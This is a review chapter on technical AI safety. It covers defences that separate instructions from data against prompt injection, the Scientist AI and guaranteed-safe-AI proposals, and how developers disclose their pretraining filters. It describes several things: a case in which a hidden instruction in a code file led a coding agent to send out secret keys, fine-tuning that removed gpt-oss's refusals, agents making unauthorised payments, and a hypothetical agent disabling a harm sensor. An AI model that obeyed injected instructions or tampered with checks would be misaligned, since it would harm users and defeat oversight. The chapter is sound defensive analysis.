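Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token one of two vectors depending on its role. An instruction token keeps its usual vector. For a data token, the software takes the numbers in the vector two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

The pair (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but points in a perpendicular direction. The rotation adds no weights to the network. An attacker cannot fake it by typing a special marker, because the software applies it based on where the text came from.

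The method works on an existing base model, which then needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples containing no attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated order in either the instructions or the data and checked whether the model obeyed it only in the instructions. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for models with the same fine-tuning and ordinary markers. Usefulness hardly changed, except for one model on one of the two measures.

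The effect on attacks was smaller. On four test sets, average attack success rates fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, from 15.3 to 8.8, from 45.6 to 28.1 and from 45 to 36. An earlier method that adds a learned vector to data tokens made almost no difference, so using a rotation seems to matter.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation their theorem calls for. This gives ASIDE too much credit because, although its rotation marks the input reliably, attention still mixes instructions and data in later layers, and the network has to learn from examples how to use the mark.

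### Attention gates

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, control the mixing itself. Their software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the conversation's formatting. Each attention head then learns how strongly tokens of one kind may draw on tokens of another. If a token at position i would normally give position j a score of z, its share of attention becomes

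$$a_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{ij})\, e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_{ik})\, e^{z_{ik}}}$$

where σ(g) is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the labels of the two tokens. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the user's request and to an order hidden in a web page. With gates of 1 and 0.1, their shares change from 50 per cent each to 91 and 9. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the page.

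Training changes only the gates. It uses pairs of answers in which the better one follows the user and the worse one follows the injected order. The table compares the method with ASIDE and SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model on the same kind of pairs. All figures are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The attack rate is the highest that attacker models reached after practising against GPT-OSS-20B, its defended versions or a newer OpenAI model.

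| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed in training | – | 38 million | 21 billion | 18,432 |
| Highest attack success rate | 97% | 85% | Not reported | 10% |
| Difficult knowledge test, with five worked examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the highest attack success rates were 99 per cent with no defence, 82 per cent with SecAlign and 1 per cent with gates. The last figure may overstate how well the gates work, because an attacker model learns from its successes, and the one trained against the gated model had so few that it probably learned little. Attackers who could see the weights needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time, but that would still take a single H100 chip only minutes.

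In this comparison, models with ASIDE's rotation almost stopped producing usable tool calls, completing 10 per cent of tasks on one agent benchmark and close to none on three others. Three of ASIDE's developers took part in the study, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result. Gates also lowered Llama's task completion rate from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent on one of four agent benchmarks. The gated GPT-OSS model warned the user about 3 per cent of injected instructions, compared with 11 per cent for the undefended model.

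Open weights are less of a problem here than for the safeguards in earlier sections, because the gates protect the person running the model, who has no reason to remove them.

### The cost in fidelity

A model can avoid obeying a sentence in a document by ignoring it, but if the user asked for a translation, that sentence will be missing. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes ignoring a sentence from treating it as material for the task. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a document that contains the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as material includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

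The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,168 such examples. The columns do not add up to 100 because a model can both obey a sentence and process it, and some answers fit no category.

| Version | Obeyed | Left out | Treated as material |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

Every defence the researchers tried made the model leave out more. No version of any model was both highly secure and highly faithful. But the loss of faithfulness is at least partly avoidable. When they trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing a sentence to ignoring it, omissions in a document-editing task fell from 53.5 to 16.8 per cent, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1 per cent of the embedded questions. They did not test attention gates, which appeared four months later.

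How much omission is acceptable depends on the use. If a suspicious passage is an attack with probability α, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is the better choice when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

where the two costs are those of losing a harmless passage and of obeying a harmful one. For a translator, a lost passage might be nine times as costly as a hijack, and the threshold is 90 per cent. For an agent that makes payments, a hijack might be 99 times as costly, and the threshold is 1 per cent. No single setting suits both.

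### Security outside the model

Even perfect separation would not secure an agent, because software still has to label the sources correctly and a trusted source can be wrong. Some tasks also require following outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. Shilov and colleagues accept these limits and describe separation as one part of a broader defence.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, recommends treating the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program, and having separate software check every action against a security policy. In one of its eleven case studies, an instruction hidden in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys and send them out with a network command that didn't require the user's approval. Separating instructions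 from data might have stopped the agent from obeying, but denying it access to the keys or blocking that command would have prevented the leak whatever the model did.

The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation of instructions and data inside the model. The record of past defences supports this, though it is hard to test. The paper's alternative, external checks, has an unsolved problem too, because someone has to turn a vague request in ordinary language into exact permissions, and the right permissions can change during the task. External checks also work only on actions. If instructions in a web page cause a model to write a misleading summary, the model takes no forbidden action, and the reader's only protection is the model's ability to tell the page's instructions from its content.

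## Theoretical proposals for non-agentic AI and proved guarantees

Checks outside a model need some way to identify dangerous actions. A fixed rule can deny an agent access to secret keys, but it isn't enough to predict whether a new chemical process will poison someone. Two proposals, both still supported mainly by argument, are meant to supply that judgement. One uses an AI that only estimates probabilities, and the other uses mathematical proof.

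### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to report a probability.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each one a weight, its posterior probability:

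$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\, P(D \mid T)$$

Here T is a theory and D the data. The prior, P(T), falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description, so simple theories start with an advantage. The second factor is the probability that the theory gives to the data. An inference machine then answers a question X by averaging over the theories, where Y is a possible answer:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

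No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum.

Scientist AI would also change the training data. An ordinary language model learns to write "the drug is safe" wherever people tend to write it, whether or not it is true. For Scientist AI, software would record the sentence as a claim by a particular source, and the model would separately estimate the probability that the drug is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this step contextualisation. It is meant to make the model explain lies and schemes in the corpus rather than imitate them. Conditional training also annotates text, but with a judgement of its quality instead of its source. The paper sets out what contextualisation has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In this later version of Scientist AI, an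 Explainer proposes relevant statements and a Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

### A guard that blocks risky actions

Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026), which places it inside a wider system of independent checks, gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose a test of the patch has produced a warning, and the world model offers three theories (the figures are invented):

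| Theory | Prior | Probability of the warning | Posterior | Probability of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound | 60% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| The patch slows the system | 30% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| The patch corrupts records | 10% | 60% | 25% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, and dividing each by their total of 0.24 gives the posteriors. The average probability of harm is

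$$0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.053$$

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the guard blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most plausible theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and allow the patch.

The average can still be too low. If the third theory is true, the risk is 20 per cent, not 5.3. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for an upper limit on the risk under the true theory, whichever that is, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). In their first theorem, they prove that, after enough observations, the true risk is no higher than the estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In this example, that is the third theory, with its estimate of 20 per cent.

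The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. It also assumes exact posteriors, which a neural network would only approximate. It does not specify how many observations are enough.

A second theorem drops the assumption of independence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where

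$$\alpha < \delta\, P(T^*)$$

and T* is the true theory. Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in a million and the developer accepts a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails. Then α has to be below one in a hundred million, and the guard has to take extremely unlikely theories seriously. One of them may well predict disaster for almost any action. In practice, the developer would not know the true theory's prior either.

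Bengio and colleagues saw this problem in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. The guard rejected almost everything when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to one. A guard that used the plain average allowed no explosions at strict thresholds but many at looser ones. Limiting the risk of each action also does little to limit the risk of a long series, since 25 actions with a 10 per cent risk each have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

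### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

A system trained to predict the world might learn to influence it, because some futures are easier to predict than others. To prevent this, the 2026 safety case requires consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that happens after the model's release can affect its score. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions of the model by how well they performed in use.

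Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind a guard, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. They prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

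Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a major harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. These arguments are reasonable, but they measure neither number. Measuring R would be hard because only good predictors matter, and random networks almost never predict well.

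Ordinary pretraining also uses a fixed dataset and doesn't reward a model for the effects of its output, yet the resulting model can imitate people who scheme. The absence of such rewards is therefore not enough to make a model safe, and the safety case depends heavily on contextualisation, its least developed part. The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not misuse, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, or prompt injection, which is the subject of the inseparability theorem.

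Some predictions make themselves true. If a trusted system put the chance of a run on a bank at 90 per cent, depositors might rush to withdraw their money, while a forecast of 5 per cent might keep them calm. Both forecasts could be accurate, so choosing between them means choosing what happens. In the safety case, separate software makes the choice using written rules that outsiders can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explores the alternative of reporting a set of predictions instead of a single number.

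### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 proposal that this would turn the system into an agent. They suggest using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, and say that laws and security measures would also be necessary. As with SafeBeam, anyone with the weights could run the system without the screening.

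The safety case also argues that a well-trained Predictor would keep all the information an ordinary language model needs to predict the next token. This supports the claim that the design need not be less capable. It also means that someone with unrestricted access could, in principle, use the Predictor to rebuild a text generator that imitates people.

### Tests so far

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, released the safety case in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The 2025 plan also included the quicker option of fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a guard. Such a guard would still have gone through ordinary pretraining and would have any tendency to imitate people that this training creates.

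LawZero has also published experiments on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence was affected. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One type of disturbance is common in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is being trained. The experiments are relevant to safety testing in general, but they did not test Scientist AI.

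An outside study tested one property that Scientist AI needs. If a source has a 70 per cent chance of being careful, and its claim is 90 per cent likely to be true if it is careful and 40 per cent if not, the claim should be 75 per cent likely overall:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models, none of which had LawZero's training, for each of these probabilities in separate conversations. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values calculated from their separate estimates by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Four models had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. Within every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate.

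Ordinary training can therefore produce much of this consistency, but a consistent model can still be wrong or dishonest. The true probabilities in the test were also between 10 and 90 per cent, while a guard against disasters has to estimate much smaller ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure or the system may behave differently during tests. They propose an alternative with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, since the verifier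 can check its output. Bengio is also an author, and something like Scientist AI could supply the world model.

Consider an AI that controls a pump filling a water tank 200 cm high:

1. The world model states that the water rises by at most 6 cm a minute when the pump is on and never rises when it is off. The AI reads a sensor once a minute, and the reading is within 2 cm of the true level.
2. The specification is that the water must never reach 200 cm.
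3. The AI proposes to run the pump only when the reading is below 190 cm, and the verifier checks this rule. If the pump is on, the true level was below 192 cm at the last reading, so it stays below 198 cm until the next. If the pump is off, the water doesn't rise. A tank that starts below 198 cm therefore never overflows.

If the sensor could be wrong by 5 cm, the water might reach 201 cm, and the verifier would reject the rule.

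People are much harder to model than machines such as pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the safety proof to hold for all of them. The wider the range, the more cautious the AI has to be. For example, a self-driving car would hardly move if its proof had to cover any pedestrian stepping out at any moment.

### Wrong models and missing requirements

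The proof about the tank fails if someone puts a garden hose in it, because the world model doesn't include hoses. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with probability at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If ε, the upper bound on the probability of failure, is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability of a full year without failure is only 59 per cent, and someone still has to justify that value of ε. The proposal also includes monitoring the system and switching to a simple backup when observations contradict the model. This would work for a slowly filling tank, but it is little help when an accident is the first sign that the model is wrong.

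They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But people might not be able to read or check that model. A hostile AI also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that can be formally analyzed as they act, and cites work on learning simplified models with measurable error.

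A specification can also leave out something important. A pump that never runs satisfies the rule against overflowing, and so does one that fills the tank with contaminated water. Such gaps are easy to see in a tank, but harder to see in a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, which needs a definition of harm and a model of what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to specify the desired behaviour at some point. They add that rules for a whole system can be simpler than rules for its parts. For example, a collision is easier to define than exactly what a car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian.

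Scientist AI would take a definition of harm written in ordinary language and weigh several interpretations of it. Data cannot always determine which interpretation is right. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" make identical predictions while the sensor works, and an agent could exploit the difference between them by disabling the sensor. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest continuing to consider both theories and treating tampering with the sensor as a harm in itself.

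### Cheaper proofs

Proving even simple properties of software has traditionally taken a lot of specialist work. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of it. They described a training loop in which one model translates mathematical statements into formal language and another tries to prove them, while a conventional program checks every proof. AI systems have since become far better at writing machine-checked proofs. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so nobody has to understand it or trust the AI that found it.

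This makes the verifier much more practical, but a proof cannot establish how fast a real pump fills a tank or what counts as harm. Easier proofs therefore help most where the world model and the specification are already clear. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include translating a program into another language without changing what it does, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. For a general-purpose assistant, most of the remaining work is in the world model and the specification.

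### The capability cost

Bengio and colleagues say that a guard must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or that AI may get around it. Guarding a frontier agent would therefore require a Scientist AI of similar ability. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tested the methods for sampling theories only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

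LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but an accurate guard with a strict threshold can still block useful actions. The formal guarantee also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true when a doctor urgently needs one.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the cost of guaranteed safe AI to come at the start. Once a specification and a verification method exist, checking another system against them should cost much less. This is plausible for pumps or DNA synthesisers, which do the same job every day, but less so for an assistant whose users keep giving it new kinds of work.

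## Developers' disclosures and expert reviews

Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI are still proposals. Outsiders find it hard to learn what companies already do before post-training, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies' own documents. These are mostly model cards and system cards, which describe a model and its safety tests, and longer technical reports. When companies name a pretraining measure in these documents, they seldom describe it well enough for others to judge it or report its measured effect.

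### gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text. The card's description of the training data omits the filters' precision and recall and the amount of text they removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

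Before the release, Wallace and colleagues attacked the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering the model's general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.

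The attacked version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its risk framework, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisory group concluded that the attacked model was below that level too. Outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

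This test is much more demanding than those most developers publish, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The attacked model could also search the web for facts that the filter had removed.

Wallace and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of the pretraining changes when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. The two models had similar general ability, but OpenAI had halved the biology data only for gpt-oss. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing and expected it to do better on biology than gpt-oss, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

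That conclusion is too broad. The comparison concerns the halving, and Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through the weapons filter. If it did, the comparison provides no evidence about that filter. Roland and colleagues' experiment also suggests that halving would have a small effect. When half of the training data had no labels, their filtered model still learned the unwanted subjects nearly as well as an ordinary one.

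### Beam

The AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three pretraining measures as safety filtering. The company removed duplicate text to make the model less likely to memorise particular passages, removed or redacted personal data, and filtered out "not safe for work" material, which mostly means sexual content. Reflection leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

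Reflection's section on safety filtering gives no figures for the amount of text removed or for the filters' precision and recall, although Reflection measured its other filters in detail. It cut its English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion and reports the amount lost at each step. For the filter that detects blank pages in scanned documents, it reports a precision of 98.2 per cent and a recall of 96.5 per cent.

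The company also had a method for measuring how much a filter harms a model's performance. It tested changes to the training data on a series of models of increasing size, and calculated how much compute a model trained on the original data would need to reach the same loss. If a model trained on the changed data needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss that would take the original 110, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.1. Reflection treated differences of less than 5 per cent as noise. The same method could have shown whether removing sexual content or personal data made the model worse.

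Beam was trained without a filter for dangerous biology. It scored 61 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of 13 open models. The test has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons. Expert biologists had a median score below 31 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. But the missing filter does not explain Beam's rank well. The top five models were within a point of one another, and Beam came only eighth on a test of general molecular biology. Nearly a quarter of its training tokens were science and mathematics text, most of it repeated during training.

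The larger gpt-oss model was among the 13, all of which scored at least 48.3 per cent. It therefore scored well above the experts' figure even though its developer had filtered out hazardous biology. The filter may have removed knowledge more specific than the test covers, or the model may have worked out answers from ordinary biology.

Reflection judges Beam by how much risk it adds beyond comparable open models, and rates it "Limited" for biological weapons. OpenAI also cited the abilities of existing open models when it released gpt-oss. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a single release, but it weakens the incentive to filter. If every developer compares its model with unfiltered competitors, each can conclude that its own unfiltered model adds little risk.

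### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5

Companies that keep their weights private disclose even less about pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes to the mix of pretraining data among the company's alignment improvements, along with changes to how it graded the model in reinforcement learning. The card's section on training data mentions only filtering, including filtering to reduce personal information, and does not explain how OpenAI changed the mix.

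OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that specialised models generated some of the training data, for purposes that include safety. The safety data could include stories about well-behaved AIs, a type of training data OpenAI had tested earlier in the year, or just examples of refusals. The summary does not specify which type OpenAI used, or at what stage of training.

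Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not identify the subjects the classifiers look for. The card's list of protections against known chemical and biological weapons consists of classifiers that screen conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft of the weights. The list does not include a weapons filter, although Anthropic had published its experiment with one the year before.

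A filter may still have been part of the classification step. If so, it left a great deal of knowledge in place, since Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5 can give specific, actionable information that would save even experts substantial time. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, and the safeguards that distinguish them are outside the model. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state might obtain the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any screening of conversations, but would still be hindered by whatever knowledge the model lacked.

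| Model | Measure before post-training | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Filter for weapons-related text | Named, with its origin |
| gpt-oss | About half as much text from several biology datasets | Described, and compared with a different model |
| Beam | Filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content | Named, with no figures |
| GPT-6 Astra | Changes to the composition of the data | Named |
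| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Deduplication and classification | Named, with no subjects |

### Why the effects are hard to isolate

To measure what a filter does, a developer needs two models that differ only in the filter. None of these companies has published such a pair for a released model, partly because of cost. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, the rate implied by Olmo 3's published costs, an unfiltered version would have cost roughly $4 million. That is a lot for a single measurement, though no more than the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. The smaller model needed slightly more than a tenth of the computing, so an unfiltered version would have cost around $400,000.

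Experiments on pretraining data are also slow and prone to error. Smaller models are faster to test but can give misleading results. Reflection found little useful signal in models that used fewer than 500 million parameters per token, and the models in Korbak and colleagues' comparison were about a quarter of that size. However, Reflection was looking for small gains in efficiency, and a large effect on safety may be easier to detect.

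Other safeguards can also hide a filter's effect. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. An unfiltered model with the same refusal training would presumably have scored zero too, so a developer has to remove the refusals to see what difference the filter makes.

The effect of one safeguard can also depend on the others, as OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated workplaces show. The table gives the share of tests that ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when the agent should ask the user first.

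| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy lowered the rate by 10.8 points for Sol but by only 0.4 for Astra, which had little misbehaviour left to prevent. A filter that removed the same knowledge from two models might likewise look valuable in a poorly protected one and almost worthless in a well-protected one. The first column also does not isolate the effect of the new pretraining data, because Astra differs from Sol in much more than its data.

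Companies have some reason to keep details of their filtering private, since a list of filtered terms could help an attacker find what the filter missed. But publishing the share of text removed, or the scores of a small filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, would help an attacker very little. Developers could also share the filters themselves. No company benefits from having instructions for biological weapons or images of child abuse in its training data, so sharing a filter for them would reveal little of commercial value.

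### Outside reviews and legal requirements

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The index has 37 indicators, on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection of safeguards from fine-tuning, but none has a title that refers to pretraining data or network design. A company that filtered its pretraining data carefully might get credit under a broader heading, such as technical safety research, but the grades do not show which companies filter or how well.

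Some of the reviewers' criticism still applies. They question the industry's reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention", and the index recommends that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection. Removing dangerous text before training would be one form of prevention, although the recommendation does not mention it.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content. Companies must give a "General description of measures taken" under the form's heading "Removal of illegal content". In its summary for Astra, OpenAI says its measures may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

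This part of the form does not require evidence that the measures work. It also covers only illegal content, while much of the text that worries safety researchers, such as published virology papers, is legal. A company can therefore complete it without mentioning a weapons filter. Elsewhere in the summary, OpenAI refers to "safety filtering" of public datasets but does not explain what the filter removes. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the form mentions the code only in connection with copyright.

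### Measures studied in public and measures in use

The best public experiments mostly use models smaller than the largest released ones. *Alignment Pretraining* compares models that differ only in their training documents about AI, but these models have 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford directly compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but they filtered medical content as a stand-in for weapons content, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. For models as large as Beam or Astra, the companies publish many safety scores but no comparison that isolates the effect of a pretraining safety measure.

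The measures companies disclose are mostly filters and changes to the data mix. Google's control tokens in PaLM 2 are an exception, but they date from 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied training on documents about well-behaved AIs, Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the training data sections of the Astra and Mythos 5 cards don't mention such documents.

Evidence that companies change the network's design for safety is weaker still. Reflection explains Beam's architecture at length, but the reasons it gives are stable training and efficiency. For instance, Beam rescales the vectors before and after each block to stop their values from growing too large. The gpt-oss card also describes the model's architecture but gives no safety purpose for any part of it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. OpenAI reports only limited growth in its models' depth since GPT-4,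 but that could be because deeper models are slower to run.
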